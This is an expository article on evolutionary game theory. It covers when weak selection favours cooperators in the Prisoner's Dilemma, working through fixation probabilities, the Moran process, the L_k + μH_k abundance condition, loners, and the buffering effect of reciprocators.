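# When weak selection favours cooperators in a Prisoner's Dilemma with reciprocating strategies

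## The game, the population and what it means to be favoured

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of populations whose members interact, earn payoffs that depend on what both sides do, and are copied according to how much they earn. John Maynard Smith and George Price founded it in the 1970s. According to *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008), their main step was to treat the payoff of a game as reproductive fitness, so that individuals in the model don't have to reason about what to do. The same equations describe genetic copying, in which offspring inherit a parent's strategy, and cultural copying, in which individuals imitate others who do well.

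A cooperator gives up some of its own payoff so that another player gains. In a well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, defectors do better because they take the help and give none. That can change when the population also includes players who cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. When payoffs affect reproduction only slightly, a linear inequality in the payoffs determines whether it does.

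### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeated

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *Transforming the Dilemma* (Taylor and Nowak, 2007) uses the customary letters for the payoffs: R is the reward for mutual cooperation, S is the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector, T is the temptation to defect against a cooperator, and P is the punishment for mutual defection.

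| | against a cooperator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| a cooperator earns | R | S |
| a defector earns | T | P |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if T > R > P > S, for example when T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. With these values, a player facing a cooperator earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. A player facing a defector earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore dominates cooperation, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. But two defectors get 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each.

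The same comparison holds for a whole population. If a share x of a very large well-mixed population cooperates, the average defector earns x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S) more than the average cooperator. Since T − R and P − S are both positive, defectors earn more at every x. Their share therefore grows from any starting mixture, and everyone ends up earning P instead of R.

The donation game is a special case with two parameters. A cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains b, with b > c, so R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. Switching to defection then gains a player exactly c, whatever the opponent does. Taylor and Nowak call this property "equal gains from switching". It shortens formulas because only the ratio b/c matters, but most Prisoner's Dilemmas lack it, so a result for the donation game may not hold for the general game. With R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, for example,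 switching to defection gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector.

The same two players now meet for m rounds. This number can be fixed, or each round can be followed by another with probability q, which gives m = 1/(1 − q) rounds on average, or ten when q = 0.9. Whether the number is fixed or random matters a lot for players who reason. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, recall the standard argument that rational players defect in a known last round because nobody can retaliate, hence also in the round before, and so on back to the start. Players who carry a fixed strategy do no such reasoning, and the payoffs of the three strategies below depend on the number of rounds only through its average.

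ALLC cooperates in every round and ALLD defects in every round. Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The payoff a_ij is what a player of strategy i earns against a player of strategy j over the whole encounter. The entries for these strategies are as follows, where the numbers in brackets are for ten rounds with the payoffs above.

| | against ALLC | against ALLD | against TFT |
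|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC earns | mR (30) | mS (0) | mR (30) |
| ALLD earns | mT (50) | mP (10) | T + (m − 1)P (14) |
| TFT earns | mR (30) | S + (m − 1)P (9) | mR (30) |

ALLD earns more than ALLC against every opponent in the table except TFT. A defector exploits a TFT player once and then earns P in each remaining round, for a total of 14 points, while two TFT players earn 30 each. Against TFT, TFT earns more than ALLD when the number of rounds m exceeds (T − P)/(R − P), which is 2 here. Against a defector, a TFT player is exploited only in the first round and earns 9, while two defectors earn 10 each. ALLC and TFT earn the same against each other and against themselves, so their payoffs differ only when defectors are present.

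TFT is one example of a reciprocator, meaning a player who ends up cooperating with unconditional cooperators and defecting against unconditional defectors.

### One step of the Moran process

To model how a population changes, one needs a rule for births and deaths as well as payoffs. The usual choice is the Moran process, a model from population genetics in which the population always has N members. Traulsen and Hauert suggest picturing a roulette wheel on which each individual has a field whose width is proportional to its fitness. A spin picks a parent, which produces one offspring. A second draw, with equal chances for everyone, picks an individual to die, and the offspring takes the vacant place. The offspring has its parent's strategy unless it mutates, which happens with probability u, in which case it takes one of the n available strategies at random.

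Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, also interpret the step as learning. A random individual reconsiders its strategy and picks a "teacher" with probability proportional to fitness. It then copies the teacher's strategy or, with probability u, tries a random one. Under this interpretation, u is a rate of experimentation, and there is no reason to expect it to be tiny.

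In symbols, let X_k be the number of players with strategy k and π_k their average payoff from encounters with the other members of the population. Their fitness is

f_k = 1 + δπ_k.

The 1 is a background fitness that has nothing to do with the game, and δ is the intensity of selection. If F is the total fitness of the population, the newcomer has strategy k with probability

(1 − u) X_k f_k / F + u/n,

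and the individual who dies has strategy k with probability X_k/N. The number of k-players goes up by one when the newcomer has strategy k and the dead individual had another, and down by one in the opposite case. Otherwise it stays where it was.

Under weak selection, even a large difference in payoff has only a small effect on the chance of reproducing. Suppose five cooperators and five defectors play one round of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Each cooperator has four cooperators and five defectors among its nine possible partners, so it earns (4 × 2 − 5 × 1)/9 = 1/3 on average. Each defector earns 5 × 3/9 = 5/3, five times as much. With δ = 0.01, a cooperator's fitness is about 1.003 and a defector's about 1.017, so without mutation the next newcomer is a cooperator with probability 0.497.

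In *Universality of weak selection*, Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010) expanded the chance that a single mutant takes over the population in powers of the selection intensity δ. They did this for a broad class of Moran processes and for processes in which individuals compare payoffs in pairs and imitate. After rescaling δ, the first-order term is the same for all of them, provided that fitness, or the chance of imitation, has a nonzero slope at the point where payoffs have no effect. A fitness of 1 + (δπ)³ fails this condition because its slope there is zero. From the second order on, the Moran processes differ from one another. Conclusions based on the first-order term are therefore fairly robust to the choice of process, while others need to be checked case by case.

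### How strong selection is, and where chance comes in

At δ = 0 the game has no effect on reproduction, so all strategies are neutral. As δ grows, payoffs affect reproduction more strongly. How this changes the outcome depends on whether the population is finite.

In an infinite population chance averages out, and the share x_k of strategy k follows the replicator equation, dx_k/dt = x_k(f_k − f̄), where f̄ is the average fitness. Put in f_k = 1 + δπ_k, and the background fitness cancels:

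dx_k/dt = δ x_k(π_k − π̄),

with π̄ the average payoff. The intensity of selection is now just a factor in front. Halve it, and the population runs through the same states at half the speed. The infinite-population limit of the Moran process has one further twist: as *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) explains, change is fast where average fitness is low and slow where it is high. That again affects speed and not direction. Whether δ is large or small, defectors replace cooperators.

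Selection also has a direction in a finite population, but the population sometimes moves against it. Traulsen and Hauert simulated a game in which one strategy dominates the other. They started the better strategy at 20 per cent and ran the simulation 100,000 times. With 10,000 individuals, the runs stayed close together and near the replicator equation's prediction, but with 100 they soon scattered widely. A strategy with the lower payoff can take over a population this small by chance, and how likely that is depends on δ.

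The measure of this is the fixation probability, the chance that a single mutant's strategy eventually takes over the whole population if no further mutation occurs. For a neutral mutant it is 1/N, because the descendants of one of the N individuals will eventually fill the population, and each individual is equally likely to be that ancestor.

Fixation probabilities also show why "weak selection" has to mean that Nδ, not just δ, is much smaller than 1. Let ρ_A be the fixation probability of one A player among B players, and ρ_B that of one B player among A players. In the Moran process the ratio ρ_B/ρ_A is a product of N − 1 factors f_B/f_A, one for each possible mixture of the two strategies. Suppose that each factor is 0.99, as it roughly is when A always earns one unit more than B and δ = 0.01. For N = 10 the product is 0.91, so B is almost as good at taking over as A. For N = 1,000 it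 is about 0.00004. The one per cent advantage is close to decisive in the larger population because it compounds over 999 factors instead of nine. When Nδ is far above 1, Traulsen and Hauert recover the replicator equation's result that a disadvantageous rare strategy practically never takes over. Formulas for weak selection in large populations therefore assume that N is large but δ is small enough to keep Nδ much smaller than 1, and *The limits of weak selection and large population size* (2016) stresses that one must say which of the two limits comes first.

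Modellers use the weak-selection limit because they can solve it, though few would claim that most games in nature barely affect reproduction. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, say that such limits often have no direct relevance to the real world but help in generalising between systems. They also point to an effect specific to weak selection, which is that dominated strategies remain in the population. In the replicator equation a dominated strategy dies out, so a modeller can delete it at the start. Under weak selection it survives at a share not far below that of any other strategy, and the others keep meeting it. Its payoffs against them, and theirs against it, can then decide which strategy is ahead.

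### Three meanings of "favoured"

Writers on finite populations use "favoured by selection" in at least three senses, and a strategy can be favoured in one sense but not in another in the same game.

One criterion compares a mutant with a neutral mutant. Selection favours A replacing B if the fixation probability of a single A player, ρ_A, exceeds the neutral value of 1/N. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) introduced this criterion for evolutionary games, to ask whether a lone reciprocator could begin to spread among defectors. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which 100 players play an indefinitely repeated donation game with rare errors. One TFT player among 99 ALLD players takes over with probability 0.013. This exceeds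 the neutral value of 0.01, so selection favours the replacement, even though the mutant fails almost 99 times in 100.

A strategy A can also be called favoured over B if ρ_A > ρ_B, meaning that a single A player is more likely to take over a population of B than a single B player is to take over a population of A. Suppose that two players earn 3 each if both use A, 2 each if both use B, and nothing if they differ. For N = 1,000 and Nδ = 0.06, the weak-selection formula for fixation probabilities gives ρ_A ≈ 0.00099 and ρ_B ≈ 0.00096. Both are below 1/N because either strategy does poorly when it is rare, so by the neutral standard selection favours neither replacement. But ρ_A is still the larger, and if mutations are rare the population spends slightly more time in the all-A state than in the all-B state. When each strategy does better against the other than against its own kind, both fixation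 probabilities can exceed 1/N.

This comparison can depend on the population size, N, as well as on the payoffs. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, consider a game in which A earns 10 against A and 3 against B, while B earns 11 against A and 1 against B. A is favoured if N is at least 19, B is favoured if N is at most 17, and they tie at 18. This happens because individuals don't play against themselves, so each individual's strategy is slightly rarer among its partners than in the whole population. The effect disappears in large populations.

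The third sense of "favoured" concerns the long run with mutation. Mutation keeps reintroducing strategies, so none is lost for good, and each has an average frequency over time, called its abundance. Without selection, each of n strategies has abundance 1/n. Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008), in *Mutation—selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, say that selection favours a strategy if its abundance is above 1/n, and "favoured" without qualification will have this meaning. They derived a linear inequality in the payoffs that determines whether a strategy is favoured, for any number of strategies.

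With only two strategies, the one with the larger fixation probability also has the larger abundance. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen showed this for well-mixed populations at any mutation rate, and *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* (2018) proves a similar equivalence under weak selection for a much wider class of populations. With three strategies, the equivalence can fail. *Mutation—selection equilibrium* gives the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 11, R = 10, P = 2 and S = 1, and adds "loners", who stay out of the game so that they and anyone who meets them get nothing. Between cooperators and defectors alone, defectors have the higher fixation probability and the higher abundance. With loners present, rare mutation and Nδ = 0.06, the abundances are 0.360 for cooperators, 0.347 for defectors and 0.293 for loners. Cooperators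 gain far more at the loners' expense than defectors do, and this outweighs their losses to defectors.

Cooperators and defectors are both above one third here, so selection favours both. A strategy can therefore be favoured without being the most abundant, or even more abundant than a particular rival. When mutation is frequent enough (Nu above 2 in this game), defectors overtake cooperators, but both remain above one third.

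All of these criteria concern strategies, and the amount of cooperative behaviour in a population is a separate quantity. A population of TFT players cooperates in every round without containing a single ALLC player. Baek and colleagues therefore compute both how often each strategy occurs in the long run and how often players cooperate. The second can be a misleading guide to the first. With ALLC, ALLD and TFT as the only strategies, no selection and rare mutation, the population spends a third of its time in each pure state and so cooperates two thirds of the time. If instead mutation keeps the three strategies in equal shares, players who meet for ten rounds cooperate in about 57 per cent of their moves. The game has no influence in either case. García and Traulsen object to this set of strategies because having two ways of cooperating and only one of defecting gives cooperation a head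 start. Comparing each strategy's abundance with 1/n removes the part of the head start that comes from counting the two cooperative strategies together, but it does not settle whether the modeller chose the right strategies.

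## The general condition for many strategies and where it comes from

To find a strategy's abundance directly, one would have to work out how often the population visits each possible mixture of strategies. With 100 players and three strategies there are 5,151 mixtures, and the number grows quickly as either figure rises. Antal and colleagues found a way round this for weak selection. In a large well-mixed population with n strategies, selection favours strategy k if

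L_k + μH_k > 0,

where

L_k = (1/n) Σ_i (a_kk + a_ki − a_ik − a_ii)

H_k = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j (a_kj − a_ij).

Here a_ij is the payoff of an i-player against a j-player, and i and j run over all n strategies. The scaled mutation rate μ = Nu is the average number of the N newcomers that pick a random strategy instead of copying a parent. The sign of L_k determines whether selection favours strategy k when mutation is rare, and the sign of H_k determines this when mutation is frequent.

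### The balance between selection and mutation

Let x_k be the share of strategy k in the population, so that a k-player earns π_k = Σ_j a_kj x_j on average. (This counts each player among its own partners, which makes no difference in a large population.) In one step of the Moran process without mutation, the newcomer has strategy k with probability x_k f_k/f̄, and the individual who dies has it with probability x_k. The expected change in x_k due to selection is therefore

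Δ_k = (x_k/N)(f_k/f̄ − 1) ≈ (δ/N) x_k(π_k − π̄),

where the approximation holds for small δ. Apart from the factor 1/N, this is the right-hand side of the replicator equation.

With probability u the newcomer instead takes a random strategy, which is k with probability 1/n, while deaths still remove k-players with probability x_k. Selection and mutation together change x_k by

(1 − u)Δ_k + (u/N)(1/n − x_k)

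per step on average. Over the long run the share of strategy k has no overall trend, so the long-run average of this expression is zero. Write ⟨ ⟩ for such an average and solve for the abundance:

⟨x_k⟩ = 1/n + N((1 − u)/u)⟨Δ_k⟩.

Mutation moves every strategy's frequency towards 1/n, so a strategy's abundance exceeds 1/n exactly when selection increases its frequency on average, that is, when ⟨Δ_k⟩ is positive.

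This equation holds at any intensity of selection, but on its own it isn't much use. To calculate ⟨Δ_k⟩ one has to know how often each mixture occurs in the long run, and that depends on the game. Weak selection gets rid of the difficulty. Δ_k already contains a factor δ. The game also alters how often each mixture occurs, but only by an amount that is itself proportional to δ, so this alteration contributes to ⟨Δ_k⟩ only at order δ². To first order, then, one can average over a neutral population, in which the game has no effect at all. *Evolutionary game dynamics in phenotype space* (2008) had developed this method for two strategies in populations whose members also differ in a visible trait. Applied to n strategies without such a trait, it gives

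⟨Δ_k⟩ = (δ/N) (Σ_j a_kj⟨x_k x_j⟩ − Σ_i Σ_j a_ij⟨x_k x_i x_j⟩),

with neutral averages on the right. The payoffs now stand apart from the averages, which depend only on chance and mutation.

### Tracing players back to a common ancestor

The average ⟨x_k x_j⟩ is the probability that two players drawn at random have strategies k and j, in that order. It would be 1/n² if all n strategies were always equally common. But players in a finite population have common ancestors, and relatives tend to share a strategy.

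Neutral strategies are interchangeable, so we only need the probability s₂ that two random players share a strategy and the probability s₃ that three do. The first player drawn has strategy k with probability 1/n, and the second has the same strategy with probability s₂, so ⟨x_k x_k⟩ = s₂/n. The remaining probability, 1 − s₂, divides evenly among the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different strategies. For three players, two particular players match and the third differs with probability s₂ − s₃, and all three differ with probability 1 − 3s₂ + 2s₃. Each of these probabilities also divides evenly among the corresponding combinations of strategies.

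To find s₂, follow the ancestry of two players back in time. Their lines meet in a given step if one line leads to that step's newcomer and the other to its parent, which has probability 2/N². A mutation falls on one of the two lines with probability 2u/N. The second number is Nu = μ times the first. Going back, one therefore reaches a common ancestor before any mutation with probability 1/(1 + μ), and a mutation first with probability μ/(1 + μ). In the former case the players certainly share a strategy. In the latter, one of them has a strategy picked at random, which matches the other's with probability 1/n. Hence

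s₂ = 1/(1 + μ) + (μ/(1 + μ))(1/n) = (n + μ)/(n(1 + μ)).

Three players have three pairs of lines that can meet and three lines that can mutate. Going back, two lines meet before any mutation with probability 2/(2 + μ), and then all three players match if the two remaining lines do, which has probability s₂. If a mutation comes first, the other two players must match and the mutated player must match them by luck, with probability s₂/n. So

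s₃ = s₂ (2n + μ)/(n(2 + μ)).

Antal and colleagues obtain the same two expressions by integrating over the time back to the common ancestor. With three strategies, two random players have the same strategy 94 per cent of the time at μ = 0.1, 56 per cent at μ = 2 and 34 per cent at μ = 100, which is close to the one third that independent random choices would give.

### Putting the pieces together

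All the averages have the same denominator, n³(1 + μ)(2 + μ). Their numerators are as follows, for three different strategies k, i and j.

| Strategies of the players drawn | Numerator |
|---|---|
| k, k | n(n + μ)(2 + μ) |
| k, j | nμ(2 + μ) |
| k, k, k | (n + μ)(2n + μ) |
| k, j, j | μ(n + μ) |
| k, i, j | μ² |

What remains is to put these into the formula for ⟨Δ_k⟩ and sort the terms by powers of μ. The terms without μ cancel, as they must, because without mutation the neutral population ends up uniform and selection has nothing to act on. The terms in μ add up to n²L_k and those in μ² to n²H_k, so that

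⟨Δ_k⟩ = δμ(L_k + μH_k)/(nN(1 + μ)(2 + μ)).

Everything here except L_k + μH_k is positive, which proves the condition. The balance between selection and mutation then gives the abundance itself:

⟨x_k⟩ = (1/n) (1 + Nδ(1 − u)(L_k + μH_k)/((1 + μ)(2 + μ))).

Strategy k is more abundant than strategy j if L_k + μH_k is larger than L_j + μH_j. The values of L sum to zero over all strategies, as do the values of H, so selection can't favour one strategy without opposing another.

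Tarnita, Wage and Nowak, in *Multiple strategies in structured populations*, write the two quantities in a form that is quicker to calculate. L_k is the payoff a_kk plus the average of row k of the payoff table, minus the averages of column k and of the diagonal. Row k lists what k-players earn against each strategy, column k lists what each strategy earns against k, and the diagonal lists what each strategy earns against its own kind. H_k is the average of row k minus the average of the whole table. Adding the same amount to every entry in a column changes neither quantity, since it raises what everyone earns against one opponent equally.

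### Rare mutation: takeovers between uniform populations

When μ is close to zero, the population nearly always consists of a single strategy. Occasionally a mutant appears, and its descendants either die out or take over before the next mutation. Only two strategies are present during a takeover, so L_k is an average of pairwise comparisons between strategy k and each rival.

Each comparison has four payoffs in it because a takeover passes through every mixture of the two strategies. If a share x of the population plays k and the rest play i, a k-player earns

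x(a_kk − a_ik) + (1 − x)(a_ki − a_ii)

more than an i-player. Averaged evenly over all x from 0 to 1, this lead is half of a_kk + a_ki − a_ik − a_ii. The same combination appears in the fixation probabilities. Let ρ_ki be the probability that a single k-player takes over a population of i-players. For weak selection and large N,

ρ_ki = (1/N) (1 + (Nδ/6)(a_kk + 2a_ki − a_ik − 2a_ii)).

The payoffs in a population of mostly i-players count double, since every takeover by a k-player has to start there. Swap k and i to get ρ_ik, subtract, and the double weights even out:

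ρ_ki − ρ_ik = (δ/2)(a_kk + a_ki − a_ik − a_ii).

Summing over all rivals gives δnL_k/2 on the right-hand side. So L_k is positive exactly when Σ_i ρ_ki > Σ_i ρ_ik, which means that k-mutants are more likely, on average, to take over the other uniform populations than other mutants are to take over a population of k-players. The average weights all rivals equally because under weak selection the population spends almost the same time in each uniform state.

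L_k is an average, so it depends on the size of each win and loss. A strategy that narrowly loses to its strongest rival can still have a positive L_k if it beats a weak one by a wide margin.

Selection acts only during takeovers, which become rarer as μ falls. Its effect on abundance doesn't shrink, however, because mutation's tendency to return abundance to 1/n weakens at the same rate. As μ approaches zero, the abundance of strategy k approaches (1/n)(1 + NδL_k/2).

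### Frequent mutation: all strategies at once

When μ is much larger than 1, newcomers with random strategies arrive so often that every strategy stays near a share of 1/n. A k-player then meets all strategies about equally often and earns the average of row k. H_k is this average minus the average payoff in the population, which is why Nowak and colleagues describe the condition H_k > 0 as a plain comparison of average payoffs.

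Mutation is "frequent" when μ = Nu, the mutation rate for the whole population, is large. A mutation rate u of one per cent gives μ = 1 in a population of 100 and μ = 100 in a population of 10,000. For any fixed u above zero, a large enough population is in the high-mutation regime. Selection makes less difference there, because for large μ a strategy's abundance deviates from 1/n by about δ(1 − u)H_k/(nu), which no longer grows with N.

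Tarnita and colleagues explain the difference between L_k and H_k geometrically. With three strategies, each possible mixture is a point in a triangle whose corners are populations with only one strategy. L_k measures how strategy k does along the two edges that meet at its corner, where it faces one other strategy. H_k measures how it does at the centre, where all three strategies are equally common. A weighted sum of these two terms is enough even for intermediate mutation rates, without separate terms for the rest of the triangle.

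### Why the mutation rate drops out for two strategies

With n = 2 the formulas give

L_1 = (a_11 + a_12 − a_21 − a_22)/2 and H_1 = L_1/2.

Then L_1 + μH_1 = L_1(1 + μ/2), which has the same sign for every μ. Selection favours strategy 1 if

a_11 + a_12 > a_21 + a_22,

however often players mutate. When each strategy is the best reply to itself, economists call the strategy that meets this condition risk-dominant.

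The reason is that with two strategies, the possible mixtures form a line instead of a triangle. A takeover passes through every mixture on this line, while frequent mutation holds the population near the middle. The payoff difference changes linearly as one strategy becomes more common, so its average over all mixtures equals its value at the midpoint. With three strategies, the midpoints of the triangle's edges are different mixtures from its centre, and a strategy may do well in one and badly in another.

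Antal, Nowak and Traulsen prove the two-strategy condition in a way that needs neither weak selection nor a large population. For players who don't meet themselves, the exact condition is

a_11(N − 2) + a_12 N > a_21 N + a_22(N − 2).

Suppose the two sides are equal. Then the payoff lead of 1-players over 2-players when there are j 1-players is equal in size and opposite in sign to their lead when there are N − j. If the process depends only on payoff differences and otherwise treats the two strategies alike, the number of 1-players is as likely to rise from j as to fall from N − j. In the long run the population therefore has j 1-players as often as it has N − j, so the strategies are equally abundant. Raising a_11 or a_12 makes strategy 1 more abundant, and raising a_21 or a_22 makes strategy 2 more abundant.

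Kandori, Mailath and Rob found the same inequality in 1993 for a process in which mutations are very rare and the population otherwise always moves towards the strategy with the higher payoff. The symmetry argument extends it to any mutation rate, and to any intensity of selection in processes that depend only on payoff differences. The Moran process with fitness 1 + δπ meets this condition only when selection is weak.

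### Cooperators, defectors and loners

The earlier game with loners, who stay out of the Prisoner's Dilemma, shows how L and H can point to different winners.

| | against a cooperator | against a defector | against a loner | L | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cooperator earns | 10 | 1 | 0 | 8/3 | 1 |
| a defector earns | 11 | 2 | 0 | 4/3 | 5/3 |
| a loner earns | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −8/3 |

Against defectors, cooperators score 10 + 1 − 11 − 2 = −2, so they would lose at any mutation rate if these were the only two strategies. Against loners they score 10, because two cooperators earn 10 each and every other payoff in that comparison is zero. The total is 8, which divided by three gives L = 8/3. Defectors score 2 against cooperators and 2 against loners, which gives L = 4/3.

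H depends only on the row averages, which are 11/3 for cooperators, 13/3 for defectors and 0 for loners. The average of the whole table is 8/3. Defectors now have the highest value. The combined expressions, 8/3 + μ for cooperators and 4/3 + 5μ/3 for defectors, are equal at μ = 2, so cooperators are the most abundant strategy when μ is below 2 and defectors are the most abundant when it is above 2.

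The results differ because defectors meet different opponents. When mutation is rare, defectors competing with loners have no cooperators to exploit. They can gain only the payoff of 2 from other defectors, whereas cooperators competing with loners earn 10 from each other. When mutation is frequent, all three strategies are present together, so defectors can earn 11 from cooperators while the loners are still there. With a mutation rate of one per cent, cooperators therefore lead in a population of 100 and defectors lead in one of 10,000.

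Higher mutation rates also bring all the abundances closer together. At Nδ = 0.06 and μ = 2, cooperators and defectors each have an abundance of 0.341, and loners have 0.318. At μ = 20, defectors are the most abundant, but all three abundances lie between 0.330 and 0.335.

Antal and colleagues construct a game in which mutation changes the ranking more thoroughly than this. Strategy 1 earns 1, 0 and 13 against strategies 1, 2 and 3, strategy 2 earns 0, 4.6 and 8, and strategy 3 earns 0, 7 and 9. Strategy 3 never earns less than strategy 2, and once strategy 2 is removed, strategy 1 always earns more than strategy 3. The usual elimination of dominated strategies therefore leaves only strategy 1. Under weak selection the values of L are 0.47, 0.07 and −0.53, and those of H are −0.07, −0.53 and 0.60. When mutation is very rare, selection favours strategies 1 and 2. The abundance of strategy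 2 falls below one third at μ = 0.125, and that of strategy 3 rises above one third at about μ = 0.89. Strategy 3 overtakes strategy 1 at μ = 1.5 and is the only favoured strategy once μ exceeds 7. When Antal and colleagues simulated this game with 30 players and Nδ = 0.09, the abundances agreed closely with the formula, even though the derivation assumes a large population.

### When some mutations are more common than others

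So far a mutant has been equally likely to take any strategy. When it instead takes strategy j with probability p_j, Antal and colleagues reduce the problem to the uniform case by duplicating strategies. For example, if one mutant in five becomes a loner, two in five become cooperators and two in five become defectors, they treat the game as having five equally likely strategies: one loner, two identical cooperators and two identical defectors. This method can approximate any set of probabilities as closely as needed.

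Written out in terms of the original strategies, the condition becomes

Σ_i p_i(a_kk + a_ki − a_ik − a_ii) + μ Σ_i Σ_j p_i p_j(a_kj − a_ij) > 0.

Rivals that mutation produces more often now carry more weight, and the mixture that mutation alone would produce replaces the centre of the triangle. Without selection, strategy k has abundance p_k, and the inequality determines whether selection raises it above that value. For two strategies with unequal p_j, the condition now generally depends on the mutation rate, because the mixture that mutation favours is no longer the midpoint.

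The lead of cooperators in the loner game depends on the assumption of uniform mutation, which makes a third of all mutants loners. Suppose instead that one mutant in five is a loner and the rest are equally likely to be cooperators or defectors. When mutation is rare, cooperators then score 0.4 × (−2) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, and defectors also score 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. If loners arise less often than that, with cooperators and defectors still equally likely, defectors are ahead at every mutation rate. If fewer than one mutant in eleven is a loner, then when mutation is rare, selection pushes cooperators below their neutral share. Uniform mutation is thus a substantive assumption about how people or genes come upon the option of staying out.

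The copying trick still requires that a mutant's new strategy does not depend on its parent's. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) drops this requirement for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It considers the eight strategies that fix a first move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection, and lets a mutation change only one of the three. Every strategy can then arise from exactly three others, so mutation alone favours none of them. Even so, TFT is the most common strategy over a much smaller range of selection intensities than under uniform mutation, and ALLD overtakes it at a much lower intensity. These calculations take the limit of rare mutation, so the pattern of mutations can matter even when mutations are rare. The pattern also affected the abundances in simulations with a higher mutation rate.

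### Other updating rules, and how large and how weak

The derivation used the Moran process only for the change due to selection and for the ancestry of players. Other processes that behave similarly in both respects give nearly the same condition.

In the Wright–Fisher process, N newcomers replace the whole population at once, and each has a parent drawn with probability proportional to fitness. Two lines of descent meet in a given generation with probability 1/N, and a mutation occurs on one of them with probability of about 2u. The ratio of the mutation probability to the meeting probability is therefore 2Nu instead of Nu. L_k and H_k are unchanged, so the condition becomes L_k + 2NuH_k > 0, and cooperators in the loner game lose their lead at Nu = 1 instead of 2.

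In the pairwise comparison process, two randomly chosen players compare payoffs, and one adopts the other's strategy with a probability that rises smoothly with the payoff difference. For small δ, the expected change due to selection is the same as in the Moran process, and without selection the two processes are identical, so the same condition applies.

*Impact of migration on the multi-strategy selection in finite group-structured populations* (Zhang, Liu and Sun, 2016) gives the exact weights for small populations. One coefficient multiplies the payoffs in L_k that players earn against their own kind, and another multiplies H_k. In a large well-mixed population, the two coefficients are 1 and Nu for the Moran process, as in the formula above, and 1 and 2Nu for Wright–Fisher. In a small population, the coefficient on own-kind payoffs is lower because a player has one fewer player of its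 own kind to meet. For rare mutation it is 1 − 2/N, or 0.98 with 100 players.

The condition also assumes that players meet in pairs. Gokhale and Traulsen (2011), in *Strategy abundance in evolutionary many-player games with multiple strategies*, repeated the derivation for three-player games. The average payoff of the population then involves four random players instead of three, and the condition becomes L_k + μM_k + μ²H_k > 0, where M_k is a third combination of payoffs. Because this is quadratic in μ, selection can in principle begin to favour a strategy and then stop favouring it as mutation becomes more frequent. A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has two players however long it lasts, so the linear condition applies.

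Nδ has to be small because each abundance deviates from 1/n in proportion to it. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, Nδ is 10, and for the loner game with rare mutation the formula would put the abundance of cooperators at 4.8, although no abundance can exceed 1. Tarnita and colleagues argue that weak selection is still a natural case, since payoffs may differ little, strategies may resemble one another, and people who imitate others may be confused about who earns what. These are reasons to expect a small δ, but whether Nδ is also small depends on how many individuals compete with one another.

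## Cooperators and defectors, alone and beside a fixed share of reciprocators

When cooperators and defectors are the only two strategies, weak selection favours cooperators if R + S > T + P, whatever the mutation rate. This inequality never holds in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because T > R and P > S.

For weak selection and large N, the fixation probability of a single cooperator exceeds 1/N if R + 2S > T + 2P, as Nowak and colleagues showed in 2004, and this inequality fails for the same reason. They also give the condition for any population size:

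R(N − 2) + S(2N − 1) > T(N + 1) + P(2N − 4).

The right-hand side exceeds the left by (N − 2)(T − R) + 2(N − 2)(P − S) + 3(T − S). The first two terms are never negative and the last is always positive, so a small population doesn't help cooperators either.

In the donation game, the two large-population inequalities fail by 2c and 3c, where c is the cost of cooperating. The benefit b cancels, so raising it does not change either shortfall. Cooperators in a well-mixed population help other cooperators and defectors alike, so the two types differ only in the cost that cooperators bear. Repeating the game for m rounds multiplies every payoff, and therefore both shortfalls, by m.

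Defectors earn more than cooperators in every mixture of the two, and in a finite population their lead is slightly larger because players don't play against themselves. The abundance of cooperators therefore stays below one half at any selection strength δ, weak or strong. Weak selection only keeps it close to that value. In the donation game with c = 1, Nδ = 0.06 and rare mutation, cooperators have an abundance of 0.485 and defectors 0.515.

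### The buffer calculation

Now suppose that a fixed share z of the population are reciprocators who never change strategy, while cooperators and defectors go on copying one another. Let x be the share of cooperators, which leaves 1 − z − x for defectors. The rest is arithmetic from the payoffs. In a long donation game a reciprocator helps a cooperator in practically every round and a defector in practically none. Per round, a cooperator then earns b(x + z) − c on average and a defector earns bx, so the cooperator's lead is

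bz − c.

Cooperators do better than defectors when z > c/b, however rare or common they are. Reciprocators help cooperators but not defectors, which gives cooperators an extra gain of bz, called the buffer effect. The size of the benefit therefore matters here, although it did not when cooperators faced defectors alone.

If the reciprocators are TFT players and the encounter lasts m rounds, a defector exploits each of them once. Over the whole encounter a cooperator earns m(b(x + z) − c) and a defector earns mbx + bz. The lead becomes b(m − 1)z − cm, and cooperators do better when

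z > cm/(b(m − 1)).

With b = 3, c = 1 and m = 10, the threshold is 10/27, or about 0.37, compared with 0.33 for a very long game. In a population with 40 per cent TFT players, 30 per cent cooperators and 30 per cent defectors, a cooperator gets help from 70 per cent of its partners and loses 1 in every round, so it earns 10 × (0.7 × 3 − 1) = 11. A defector earns 9 from cooperators and 1.2 from the first round with TFT players, for a total of 10.2. With 10 per cent cooperators and 50 per cent defectors, the averages fall to 5 and 4.2, but cooperators still lead by 0.8. With 35 per cent TFT players, defectors lead by 0.55, although that share would be enough for cooperators to lead in a very long game.

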